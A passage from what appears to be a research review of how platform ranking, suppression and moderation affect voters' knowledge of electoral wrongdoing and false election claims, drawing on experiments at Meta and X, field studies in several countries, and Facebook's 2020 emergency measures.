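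The change had large effects on what people saw. They spent much less time on the platforms, and political material and material from untrustworthy sources both increased. On Facebook, they saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends. Yet after three months the researchers detected no change in political attitudes, knowledge or offline behaviour. They wrote that their results "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves*, 2023).

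In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested a narrower change. During the 2020 campaign, they cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more from the other side, but the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitude, including opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

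These experiments involved real users in a real campaign, so the criticism of Epstein and Robertson's laboratory setting does not apply to them. But all the participants had used the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of removing it but not any effect it had already had.

### Switching the feed on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching users between X's chronological and algorithmic feeds in both directions. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts a user followed, and the algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts the user did not follow. X let users choose between the feeds in 2023, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help by paying people to use one or the other.

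The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The design amounts to two experiments, because the researchers switched the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 people who had started without it and off for some of the 3,759 who had started with it.

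| Outcome | People who stayed on the chronological feed | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans favour, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
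| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

The effects of switching on are all unlikely to be due to chance, but those of switching off could easily be. Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved opinion in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of this shift, although the sample was too small to be sure.

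Party loyalty did not change, nor did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) suggests that opinions on current issues move more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. The researchers did not measure votes, and a person can come to think worse of Zelensky and still vote as before, so their result does not translate directly into an election outcome.

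#### Less news in the feed

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their chronological and algorithmic feeds. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. The shares of liberal and conservative outlets both fell by more than half. The share of posts from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. The algorithm increased conservative posts by more than liberal ones, though liberal posts still outnumbered them.

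The loss of news may matter more for accountability than the conservative tilt, since voters often learn of official misconduct from reporters. But the comparison does not show that X targeted journalism or suppressed a particular story. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so news may have appeared less often simply because most of it gets few reactions. The same system might promote an exposé that angered readers.

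#### Why the shift did not reverse

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts that people follow. People who turn it off keep the accounts it led them to follow. Participants who moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts the algorithm had shown them. In a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher for these participants than for users who had never switched.

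The survey answers fit this explanation. Among people who used the algorithmic feed throughout, 41% lacked a positive view of Zelensky. The share was the same among those who had just spent seven weeks on it, but 33% among those who stayed on the chronological feed.

However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the explanation depends on comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality, since people who change a default setting may react differently when someone else changes it back.

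### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments at Meta and X disagree less than they appear to. Both found that switching an algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The X study did find an effect from switching it on, which the Meta studies did not test. The Meta studies are therefore good evidence that a few months without ranking will not change people's politics, but much weaker evidence that ranking never changed them.

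The two companies' algorithms may also differ in their effects. In 2023 X's feed favoured conservative material for users of both parties. An algorithm that instead gave each side more of what it already liked could push people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

Switching a whole ranking system on or off also shows only roughly what a company could do if it tried. Gauthier and colleagues, whose own experiment did not change affective polarisation, cite a 2025 experiment that did. It used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in people's X feeds. Someone trying to influence voters would probably target particular posts in the same way.

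Effects also tend to shrink when people have plenty of other information. Biased search rankings influenced Americans choosing between Australian politicians they didn't know far more than Indians choosing between politicians they knew. The Meta studies ran during a presidential campaign that was almost impossible to avoid, whereas the X study ran in the summer of a year without a national election.

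Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people leave everyone else's feed unchanged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) points out that ranking can also influence attitudes indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of post and so changing what people write. An experiment like Meta's cannot detect this, because other users keep writing for the old algorithm. Experiments on suppression have a similar problem. Someone whose feed hides a story may still hear about it from a friend, which is less likely when the platform hides it from everyone.

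### A small effect in a close race

The Facebook turnout experiments are the best basis for estimating votes, since they checked who had actually voted. Suppose a platform sends a similar message only to people who it thinks support candidate A, and make these assumptions:

1. The election has a million registered voters, half of whom prefer A and half B, and 700,000 of them vote.
2. Of the million, 600,000 have accounts on the platform, again split evenly.
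3. The platform sends the message to the 300,000 users it classifies as A's supporters and is right about 80% of them. The message therefore reaches 240,000 supporters of A and 60,000 supporters of B.
4. It raises turnout by 0.24 percentage points in both groups, as in 2012, and everybody votes for the candidate they prefer.
5. It has no effect on friends, and B's campaign does not find out and respond.

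The message then produces 720 extra votes, 576 for A and 144 for B. A's net gain is 432 votes, or about 0.06% of the votes cast. If the true effect on turnout were at the bottom of the 2012 confidence interval, the gain would be 54 votes, and at the top it would be 792. Relaxing the fifth assumption could also increase the gain. If each new voter brought two friends to the polls, as Jones and colleagues estimate, and those friends had the same mix of preferences, A would gain 1,296 votes.

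A gain of 432 votes would decide very few elections. Epstein and Robertson calculated that half of American presidential elections had a margin of at least 7.6%, which is more than a hundred times as large. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The company would have to predict which race would be that close, or run the scheme in many places, which would make exposure more likely.

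The same arithmetic applies to a hidden story. Suppose the platform buries a damaging report about A that 300,000 people would otherwise have seen. Each reader who would have switched from A to B changes the margin by two votes, so 216 such readers, or about one in 1,400, would account for the same 432 votes. The X experiment could not detect an effect anywhere near that small, since even its larger half had a margin of error of two or three percentage points. A null result from a survey of a few thousand people therefore cannot rule out an effect large enough to decide a very close race.

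### Hidden evidence

None of these experiments hid true evidence of electoral wrongdoing. Facebook's turnout messages contained no such evidence. All participants in Epstein and Robertson's experiments could open the same 30 pages. The Meta and X studies changed the general mix of posts without singling out allegations about the conduct of an election.

According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), a 2014 study by Facebook employees and academics removed emotionally positive posts from some users' feeds and emotionally negative ones from others', and the users' own language changed to match what they saw. Critics objected that Facebook had not asked for consent or told anyone. The paper adds that, as far as its authors know, no major platform has since admitted to a similar manipulation.

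In deactivation experiments, participants lose access to a whole platform. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes one from the 2022 French presidential election, in which researchers randomly assigned some people to deactivate their accounts. Those who stayed on Facebook knew more about politics than those who left. This supports the idea that people do not fully replace what a platform stops showing them, but losing all of Facebook is very different from losing a single report on it.

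Participants in the search experiments mostly read the first page of results, as people do on real search engines. Epstein and colleagues cite data from February 2017 in which 88.6% of clicks went to the first page. This pattern supports the narrower inference that moving a photograph of a falsified tally sheet to page five would keep most readers from seeing it.

The effect of hiding the photograph is harder to infer. The X study measured small average shifts in opinion among ordinary users, but evidence of a false count matters mainly if it reaches someone who can get the count corrected.

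Researchers could test part of this by inventing an election and showing a tally sheet to some participants but not others. That would measure whether people believe such evidence, though not whether a court would act on it. A field experiment that hid genuine evidence during a real election could cause the harm it was meant to measure.

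## Field studies of voters who learn about electoral wrongdoing

Researchers can deliver true information to randomly chosen places and compare them with places that did not receive it. This gives an idea of what voters lose when evidence never reaches them, without researchers having to hide any. The comparison is imperfect because a leaflet that was never printed differs from a story that a platform buried after some people had seen it.

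Only a few of these studies are about electoral wrongdoing. Many more are about corruption by incumbents, which belongs in the same category as damaging stories about candidates.

### Inviting reports in Colombia

In *All Eyes on Them*, Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro (2022) tested whether Facebook ads could get Colombians to report electoral wrongdoing in the October 2019 mayoral elections. They chose 473 municipalities at random to receive ads about reporting. Another 225 received an ad that gave only the election date. The ads began three days before the vote and reached 4.4 million people, about a third of the adults in the sample.

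Some of the reporting ads linked to a website where the Misión de Observación Electoral (MOE), an independent monitoring group, collects reports of vote buying, intimidation, ballot fraud and other offences. Others urged people to report but did not say where, and some included both the link and the appeal.

In 29% of the comparison municipalities, at least one person sent the MOE a report. The reporting ads raised that share by 10.6 percentage points. They also raised the share of municipalities that produced a report with useful evidence from 16% to about 25%. Ads that included the link raised the share of municipalities with any report by about 15 points, whereas ads that only asked people to report made no measurable difference. Apparently, many people had seen something to report but did not know where to report it.

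Wrongdoing was harder to measure because the ads changed how much people reported it. Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro therefore counted irregularities reported in the news, leaving out stories that began with a report to the MOE. The press covered an irregularity in 16% of the comparison municipalities, and the ads lowered this share by 5.5 percentage points.

They also tested the vote counts against Benford's law, a pattern found in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, in which about 12% of second digits are 0 and only 8.5% are 9. People who invent or alter totals tend not to reproduce this pattern. Counts departed from it in 52% of the comparison municipalities, and the ads reduced that share by 8.7 percentage points. A departure does not prove fraud, and some of the 52% probably have innocent explanations. But innocent departures should be equally common in both randomly chosen groups,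 so the difference between the groups is better evidence than any one municipality's result.

Before the campaign, the researchers asked local people which candidates were likely to cheat. Candidates rated more likely than average to cheat lost 2.5 percentage points of vote share where the reporting ads ran. Few of them are likely to have feared prison, since only 2.5% of the reports from 2010 to 2018 in the database of Colombia's watchdog over public officials had led to a ruling by the end of the period, and another 12.4% were still under investigation. But the investigations are public and can damage a candidate who is never convicted.

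The campaign depended on Facebook agreeing to run the ads. If the company had rejected them as unproven allegations about an election, the 473 municipalities would probably have looked much like the other 225, and voters would not have known what information they had missed.

### Photographing the count in Afghanistan

The closest real study to the example of a poll worker's photograph comes from Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010. For *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) photographed tally sheets at polling centres before officials added up the results, a process that took about a month. They then compared each photograph with the figures recorded for that centre afterwards. The two would match in a clean election, but they differed at 78% of the polling centres observed. Candidates connected to the officials in charge of adding up the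 results gained an average of 3.5 fraudulent votes per polling station, or 13.7% of their average total there.

Callen and Long also ran an experiment at 471 polling centres. They delivered a letter to the managers of 238 of them, explaining that somebody would photograph the tally sheet and compare it with the official result. Candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials at 8.1% of the centres that received the letter, compared with 18.9% of those that did not. Votes for politically powerful candidates fell from about 21 to about 15 per polling location.

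That was enough to matter, because each province elected several members and the last winner often only narrowly beat the next candidate. Connected candidates received enough votes to rank among the winners at 49.7% of polling stations without the letter and 38.2% of those with it.

The letters went to officials, not voters, and they worked before anyone had published a photograph. Officials have a reason not to alter the count if they expect a photograph to reach someone with the power to act, but that reason is weaker if they expect a platform to bury it. Suppression could therefore increase fraud even where no witness posts anything.

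But a photograph can be useful without a social network. Any Afghan could complain to a UN-backed electoral commission, which in 2010 threw out about a quarter of the ballots, changing who won 30 seats. Where such a body exists and accepts evidence directly, a platform has less power over whether anyone corrects the count.

A similar trial in Uganda, described in *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*, had weaker results. Letters announcing that tallies would be photographed led more polling officials to post them, as the law required, and reduced the number of suspicious digit sequences. The letters lowered the president's share of the vote in some analyses but not in others. They may also have benefits beyond the count, because a fairer election can improve people's view of their government's legitimacy, according to *Election Fraud and Government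 Legitimacy in Afghanistan* by J-PAL, a research centre that runs and collects randomised trials.

### Which networks carried news of fraud in Russia

Neither experiment measured whether ordinary people learned about the fraud. Reuter and Szakonyi (2013) studied this question in *Online Social Media and Political Awareness in Authoritarian Regimes*, after Russia's parliamentary election of 4 December 2011. Independent evidence of fraud was strong. In a Moscow experiment that Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro cite, the ruling party's vote share was 10.8 percentage points lower at polling stations to which researchers had randomly sent observers. State television hardly mentioned the fraud.

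Reuter and Szakonyi used a survey of 1,600 Russians from later that month. Only 19% thought that violations had been serious enough to affect the result, while 55% thought that violations had been insignificant or had not occurred. After allowing for age, education, political views and use of other media, the researchers estimated how likely people were to believe that fraud had changed the result:

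| Networks used | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Neither Facebook nor Twitter | 18% |
| One of the two | 22% |
| Both | 27% |

The Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki had far more users but no measurable effect. Reuter and Szakonyi explain the difference by what activists posted. The opposition blogger Alexei Navalny had more than 250,000 followers on Twitter and about 60 on VKontakte. Activists may have avoided the Russian networks partly because the government could pressure those companies more easily. Five days after the vote, the security service summoned VKontakte's owner, who said it had asked him to close several opposition groups. If activists did stay away for this reason, the threat of suppression kept evidence off the most popular networks without anyone having to delete it.

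Among people who did not use Facebook, 85% had heard about the protests that followed the election, but far fewer believed that fraud had decided the outcome, so word of mouth did not make up for the lack of social media. Social media did not replace the press either, since the effect of using Facebook and Twitter was more than three times as large in regions with relatively free newspapers as in regions with the least free ones. This was probably because activists in the freer regions had more reporting to share.

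The study is weaker evidence than an experiment because people choose which networks to join, and those who already suspected fraud may have preferred Facebook. Reuter and Szakonyi argue against this explanation, noting that the effect was statistically significant among Vladimir Putin's supporters, who had less reason to suspect fraud beforehand, but not among his opponents. But both estimates were about 3 percentage points, and the one for opponents was only less precise. The sample also included only about 80 Facebook users and 25 Twitter users.

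The survey measured belief in fraud, which false claims of fraud would also increase. That belief was correct in Russia in 2011, but the same increase after a clean election would be evidence of harm.

### Audits and local radio in Brazil

Studies of corruption in office can measure how people vote once they know about it, which research on fraud mostly cannot. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used a lottery that Brazil's federal government began in 2003 to select municipalities for audits of how they had spent federal money. The government put a summary of each audit online and sent it to the media. Auditors found, for example, that one town had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost R$1 million, and that the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

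Ferraz and Finan studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for re-election in October 2004. They compared mayors whose audits were published before the vote with mayors whose audits revealed the same number of corrupt acts but were published after it. Publication before the vote had little effect on the average mayor, but it cut the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points for mayors with two corrupt acts and by almost 14 points for those with three.

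Local radio increased the audits' effect on mayors' chances of re-election. In municipalities with one station, publishing an audit that found two violations cut the mayor's chance by 11 percentage points. In places with local radio where the audit found no corruption, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points.

Anyone in these municipalities with an internet connection could have read the summary, whether or not there was a local radio station. Where there was one, radio also brought the information to people who had not looked for it. Demotion on a platform removes this kind of exposure. The radio result is less secure than the main one because the stations were not placed at random, though it held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in education, town size, political competition and other media.

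### Saturation in Mexico

*Mass Political Information on Social Media*, by Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, describes an experiment that varied how widely information was distributed. In the last week before Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, the transparency group Borde Político bought 26-second Facebook ads reporting how much irregular spending federal auditors had found in each municipality. The researchers randomly divided 128 municipalities into three groups, in which the ads targeted none, 20% or 80% of the electorate. They also randomly chose which neighbourhoods to target within the municipalities that received ads.

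The ads helped incumbents with clean audits more than they hurt those with bad ones. In targeted neighbourhoods, the mayor's party gained 6 to 7 points if auditors had found little or nothing wrong, and lost 2.4 points if they had found more than the median level of irregularities, though that loss could easily be due to chance. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that voters may already have known about the worst mayors, or that those mayors' parties had few supporters left to lose in a year when a new party swept the country.

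The gains for honest incumbents depended heavily on how many other people the ads targeted:

| Share of electorate targeted | Gain in targeted neighbourhoods | Gain in untargeted neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 to 8 points | Almost as large |
| 20% | 2 to 3 points | Negligible |

Only about 15% of targeted adults watched at least three seconds of an ad. If only those viewers had changed their votes, roughly four in ten of them would have had to switch to produce the estimated 6-point gain. Either most of the effect came from people talking to each other, or the estimate is too high, or both. The gains were larger in municipalities where more people were friends on Facebook, which supports the first explanation, but the estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11 points.

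The Mexican figures suggest that a company may be able to take away most of a story's influence by demoting it, without hiding it from everyone. When the ads target 80% of voters, the gain is 7.5 points in targeted neighbourhoods and 6.5 in the others, so the average across the municipality is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 6.5, or 7.3 points. With 20% targeted, the average is 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5 points. Cutting the audience by three-quarters removes more than 90% of the effect, because the remaining readers are too few to start a conversation. The exact ratio depends on noisy estimates.

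### Six trials that changed almost nothing

The largest set of coordinated experiments points the other way. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, in which separate teams planned seven trials in six developing countries and agreed beforehand to publish the results whatever they were. Six trials went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Each gave individual voters accurate information about how their politicians had performed, by leaflet, text message or video, within two months of an election.

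Most of the teams first asked voters what they thought of the politician, to separate good news from bad. News was good if it showed that the politician had done better than the voter believed, or if it confirmed a voter's high opinion. The researchers expected good news to raise support for incumbents and bad news to lower it.

Across 24,007 observations, good news about politicians raised support for them by an estimated 0.62 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19), and bad news raised it by an estimated 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Voters' beliefs about their politicians had almost no correlation with the politicians' actual performance, so voters had much to learn. Dunning and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected an effect on 5% of voters, but a smaller effect could still decide a close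 race.

Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. The Metaketa trials avoided that bias, so they are a reason to doubt that the Brazilian and Mexican effects are typical. But the studies also differ in ways that help explain their results.

Saturation is the most convincing explanation, because Enríquez and colleagues tested it directly. The Metaketa trials informed voters privately, one at a time, while radio and mass advertising reach many people at once. Someone who hears on the radio that the mayor overpaid for a road knows that the neighbours heard it too, and can discuss it with them or join them in backing a rival. Even within Brazil, audit results changed votes when they were broadcast but not when the Metaketa trial gave them to voters privately.

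Prior beliefs explain why the same report can have opposite effects. Ferraz and Finan infer that Brazilian voters assumed some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected. In another Mexican experiment, described in *Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability*, Arias, Balán and colleagues found that revealing malfeasance increased support for the incumbent's party. Suppression can therefore harm the politician it seems to protect. A platform that removed all audit reports in Mexico to avoid controversy would mainly have hurt honest mayors.

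Credibility probably matters, but it does not explain these differences, because most of the Metaketa trials drew on audits, official records or expert assessments, much like the studies that found effects. None of the studies shows how voters would respond to a stranger's photograph of a tally sheet that no auditor has verified, although evidence of fraud often first appears in this form.

Timing does not explain the differences in results either. The Mexican ads ran in the final week, the Metaketa teams delivered their information within two months of voting, and some of the Brazilian audits came out more than a year ahead. The Mexican result shows that true information can change votes within a week, so suppressing it for only a week could prevent that change.

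### What state censorship adds

These studies add information to places that lacked it. Research on censorship comes nearer to measuring what happens when somebody powerful takes it away.

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the spread of fast mobile internet using surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, people approved less of their government as mobile internet reached their region. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further if that government censored newspapers and television. After real scandals, such as those revealed by the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, perceptions of government corruption rose more in regions with mobile internet.

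A fall in approval does not always mean that voters have learned something true. In Europe, the spread of mobile internet reduced the vote for governing parties, but only populist parties gained those votes, and the internet carries both true and false accusations. Countries that censor also differ from others in many ways that a survey cannot fully capture. Still, the link with actual scandals suggests that censorship keeps some true information about corruption from changing people's minds.

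People who are given a way around censorship do not necessarily seek out the information it hides. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting around government blocks and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the software never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers also encouraged some students to read such sites for a few months, partly by paying them for correct answers to news quizzes, and many kept reading afterward. These students' knowledge of politics and opinions of the government changed substantially. Unlike voters in the Mexican municipalities, they shared only a little of what they learned, in their case with roommates, perhaps because discussing banned subjects is risky.

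People who have never seen a kind of information may not want it enough to look for it, even when access is free. Chen and Yang's result therefore weakens a common defence of platforms, that anyone who wants a suppressed story can find it elsewhere. But these students had grown up with censorship, and most voters in democracies, who are used to a free press, would probably search more.

### Hidden and visible suppression

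Suddenly blocking a site that people already use can give them access to more political information than they had before. In September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which millions of people in mainland China used mainly for ordinary photographs. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that many of these users installed software to get around the block, and that the same software let them reach every other site the government had blocked for years. People who had shown no interest in politics joined Twitter and Facebook, followed Chinese activists and read banned Wikipedia pages about politics.

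This backlash required three conditions together. The block was sudden, so people noticed it. It took away something they enjoyed every day, so they had a reason to get round it, and they had a way to do so. The Beijing students also had a way round the blocks, but most had no habit of reading foreign news and so did not miss it.

Hidden suppression avoids the backlash because it doesn't disrupt users' habits. A feed that demotes one story still works, so users have no reason to look elsewhere and may even take the lack of coverage as a good sign.

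Hiding a story works best before many people have seen it, which gives the company little time to decide. If people later find out, the company has to explain both the suppression and the secrecy. Visible removal allows the author to appeal and critics to dispute the reason given. For false polling dates and similar posts, an open removal with a stated reason therefore harms accountability less than a secret demotion, even though it is more likely to draw attention to the post.

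Evidence about state censorship applies only partly to companies. A government can block every foreign network at once and imprison people who share banned material. A company controls only its own service, so users can read a suppressed story on another one without special software. When a single company visibly suppresses a story, the story should therefore leak faster than it would under state censorship, and the backlash should be at least as strong. This has happened in some company cases since 2020. For the same reason, Guriev and colleagues' comparison of censored and uncensored countries probably overstates how much one platform could hide.

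A company may be better able than a government to hide suppression. A government that blocks a foreign site usually leaves users with a page that will not load, whereas a platform can demote a single post. Users in a democracy may also be less suspicious than people who know that their government censors.

The distinction between states and companies no longer holds when a government works through a company. Reuter and Szakonyi write that governments in China, Russia and Iran have used their leverage over domestic networks to contain opposition. If a government persuades a platform to demote a story, users cannot easily see the suppression, and the government does not have to run the platform itself.

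Evidence of a falsified count is especially vulnerable to suppression because it is new and few people have it. Blocking it wouldn't interrupt anyone's reading habits, so the kind of backlash that followed the Instagram block is unlikely to protect it. The witness is the person most likely to notice, if the platform removes the post openly. The evidence's survival then depends on whether the witness knows of somewhere else to send it. In Colombia, a link to a reporting website was enough to make a large difference.

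## Studies of the benefits of moderating false election claims

False election claims can deprive people of their votes, expose election staff to threats and help a defeated candidate resist an honest result. Most studies of whether platforms can reduce these harms cover the United States in 2020 and 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suppressed such claims more aggressively than usual.

### What the false claims did

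In 2020 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook had left up many posts that broke its own rules against false voting information, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Fact-checkers worked so slowly that such posts reached their audience first. Researchers seldom know how many people these posts kept from voting, because people who stay at home leave no record of why.

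Threats against election staff often follow an accusation. After the 2020 election, allies of Donald Trump spread security-camera footage of two Georgia poll workers, Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, and said it showed them counting ballots hidden in suitcases. State investigators found that the "suitcases" were standard containers holding ordinary ballots. Both women received death threats, and in 2023 a jury ordered Trump's former lawyer Rudy Giuliani to pay them $148 million. A check for forgeries would not have caught the false claim, because the footage was genuine.

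The accusation was part of a wider claim that fraud had cost Trump the presidency. Courts, recounts and audits tested that claim in several ways:

- Trump and his allies filed more than 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them. Judges dismissed many on procedural grounds, but some examined the evidence, including a Nevada judge who found no proof that fraud had affected the result.
- Georgia counted its five million ballots three times, once entirely by hand, and Joe Biden won each count.
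- A recount in Wisconsin's two largest Democratic counties, which Trump's campaign paid for, added 87 votes to Biden's lead.
- Republicans in Arizona's Senate commissioned a private review of Maricopa County's ballots. It gave Biden 99 more votes than the official count and Trump 261 fewer.

Some fraud occurred. The Associated Press found fewer than 475 potential cases in the six states that Trump disputed, where Biden's combined lead was about 311,000 votes.

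On 6 January 2021, Trump supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was certifying the result. Many of them believed his claim of election fraud and had used social media to organise. But Trump also made the claim in speeches and on television, so it is hard to say how much of the attack any platform could have prevented.

### Facebook's emergency limits

Facebook prepared 63 emergency "break the glass" measures for the 2020 election to slow the spread of harmful posts. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) compared the timing of these measures with what American adults shared from July 2020 through January 2021.

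The team, which included Meta employees, examined 12.1 million posts shared at least 100 times. They counted about 114,000 as misinformation because outside fact-checkers had rated them, or closely matching posts, false. In one, a video shared 115,000 times, a woman said that poll workers were handing out Sharpie pens to invalidate ballots. Many of the 114,000 had nothing to do with voting, such as a post about Kamala Harris's views on abortion that was shared 468,000 times.

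| Period | Known emergency measures | Views of labelled misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| July to 8 October 2020 | Few | Fell steadily from about 50 million a day |
| 9 October to 3 November | Limits on unfamiliar links, groups and invitations | Near zero just before the vote |
| 4 November | The same | Jumped |
| 5 to 30 November | Demotion of posts alleging voter fraud, among others | Fell again to very low levels |
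| December | Facebook lifted at least 34 of the 63 | Rose again |

Facebook took several measures to limit how fast material could spread. From 9 October, a "virality circuit breaker" slowed the distribution of links to websites that Facebook did not recognise and that might contain misinformation. From 15 October, a user could send only 100 invitations to a group, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. Two days after the vote, Facebook began demoting posts that people had passed along in long chains.

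A small demotion has a large effect on a long chain of shares because it applies at every step. Suppose each share of a post leads to 0.9 further shares on average. The original and all its shares then total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10. If demotion cuts new shares by a fifth at each step, each share leads to only 0.72 more, and the total falls by almost two-thirds, to about 3.6.

Posts that fact-checkers rated false spread mostly from friend to friend on Facebook, and ordinary users started 89% of them. Other material spread mainly from Pages, the public accounts of celebrities, politicians and news outlets, which can reach millions of followers directly. González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's regular rules explain much of the difference. A Page with two false ratings in 90 days lost visibility, as did a group with three, but ordinary users did not face the same penalty.

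### What else could explain the fall

Views had been dropping for three months before the circuit breaker began, so the emergency measures cannot explain the whole fall. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that Facebook was already tightening its moderation in ways it had not made public. They argue that interest in politics should rise before a presidential election, so a steep decline in political misinformation is hard to explain without action by the company.

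Users may also have posted fewer false claims. The count includes misinformation about Covid-19, and a wave of it in July could have made the starting point unusually high. The count also omits false posts that no fact-checker reviewed. The researchers therefore looked separately at posts from Pages, groups and websites with at least two false ratings. Those posts declined before the election too, though less steeply.

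The rise in December fits the moderation explanation better, because Facebook had just lifted many of the limits and December is not usually a busy month for politics. But in December 2020 Trump was still contesting the result, and on 19 December he called his supporters to Washington for 6 January, so more people may have been posting false fraud claims whatever Facebook did.

The near-zero figure before the vote is also weak evidence about fraud claims in particular. According to the journalist Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, which González-Bailón and colleagues quote in their timeline, Facebook was then removing only lies about the voting process, such as "Democrats vote on Wednesday" and a claim that people with unpaid parking tickets could not vote. Facebook began demoting posts containing keywords for voter fraud on 5 November, the day after views of misinformation had jumped. The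 decline later that month is therefore more relevant evidence, but Facebook introduced several other measures at about the same time, and interest in the election may have faded once news organisations declared Biden the winner on 7 November.

### The same tool against true claims

The keyword demotion is also some of the best evidence for the opposing case. For 25 days, Facebook reduced the reach of a whole class of political claims by searching for certain words. Keyword matching cannot distinguish false fraud claims from true ones, so a poll worker describing real ballot fraud would probably have used the same words and reached fewer people too.

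Limits on long chains are also hardest on people like that poll worker, who need friends to pass their evidence on. A newspaper can reach most of its readers directly. The median American user had 273 friends, while CNN's Page had about 40 million followers.

Outsiders could see very little of this. González-Bailón and colleagues worked out the dates from a leaked congressional memo, news reports and Horwitz's book, because Meta refused to give its own academic partners more detail. According to the memo, Facebook mistakenly switched off three measures too early in December and decided not to restore them, partly because the change was "not likely to be obvious".

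Defenders of the measures can reply that Facebook would have this power even if it never used it on fraud claims, because it ranks every feed. On this view, the danger comes from using the power secretly, and the remedy is disclosure and outside oversight. Meta says publishing details would help people evade the measures next time. That is a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret during an election, but a weaker reason to withhold them from researchers years later.

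Defenders can also point out that the suppression was far from complete. The first Stop the Steal group, which campaigned to overturn the result, appeared on 4 November and had more than 360,000 members when Facebook removed it the next day. Dozens of copies replaced it. A single photograph of a tally sheet might not stay in circulation if it were removed in the same way.

### Removing accounts after 6 January

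Two days after the attack on the Capitol, Twitter suspended Trump, and it removed about 70,000 other accounts over the following days. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a 2024 paper in *Nature* in which McCabe and colleagues studied the effect using more than 500,000 American accounts. They found that the share of tweets and retweets linking to misinformation fell sharply right after the removals.

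Followers of the removed accounts no longer had those accounts' posts to share. Many other users who had regularly spread misinformation, including followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, left voluntarily. Kevin Esterling, a co-author, calls this a spillover effect and says in UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024) that it reduced the circulation of misinformation "on the platform as a whole".

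McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much of the fall the removals caused, because the attack also changed what people talked about. Some users probably also took the same material to Telegram or Gab, where the researchers could not track them.

*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compared Twitter users with similar accounts on Reddit, whose users had followed the same events, to try to separate the effect of the removals from that of the news. It measured ideology by the news sites that people linked to. Twitter users moved further from the political centre immediately after the removals, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*, and then drifted back over the following year, while the Reddit accounts showed neither change. Conservatives were also less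 likely to stay active on Twitter, which may account for part of the apparent improvement.

The effect may also fade. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the removals sharply reduced content from a group of right-wing accounts that had included Trump's, but that the decrease partly reversed.

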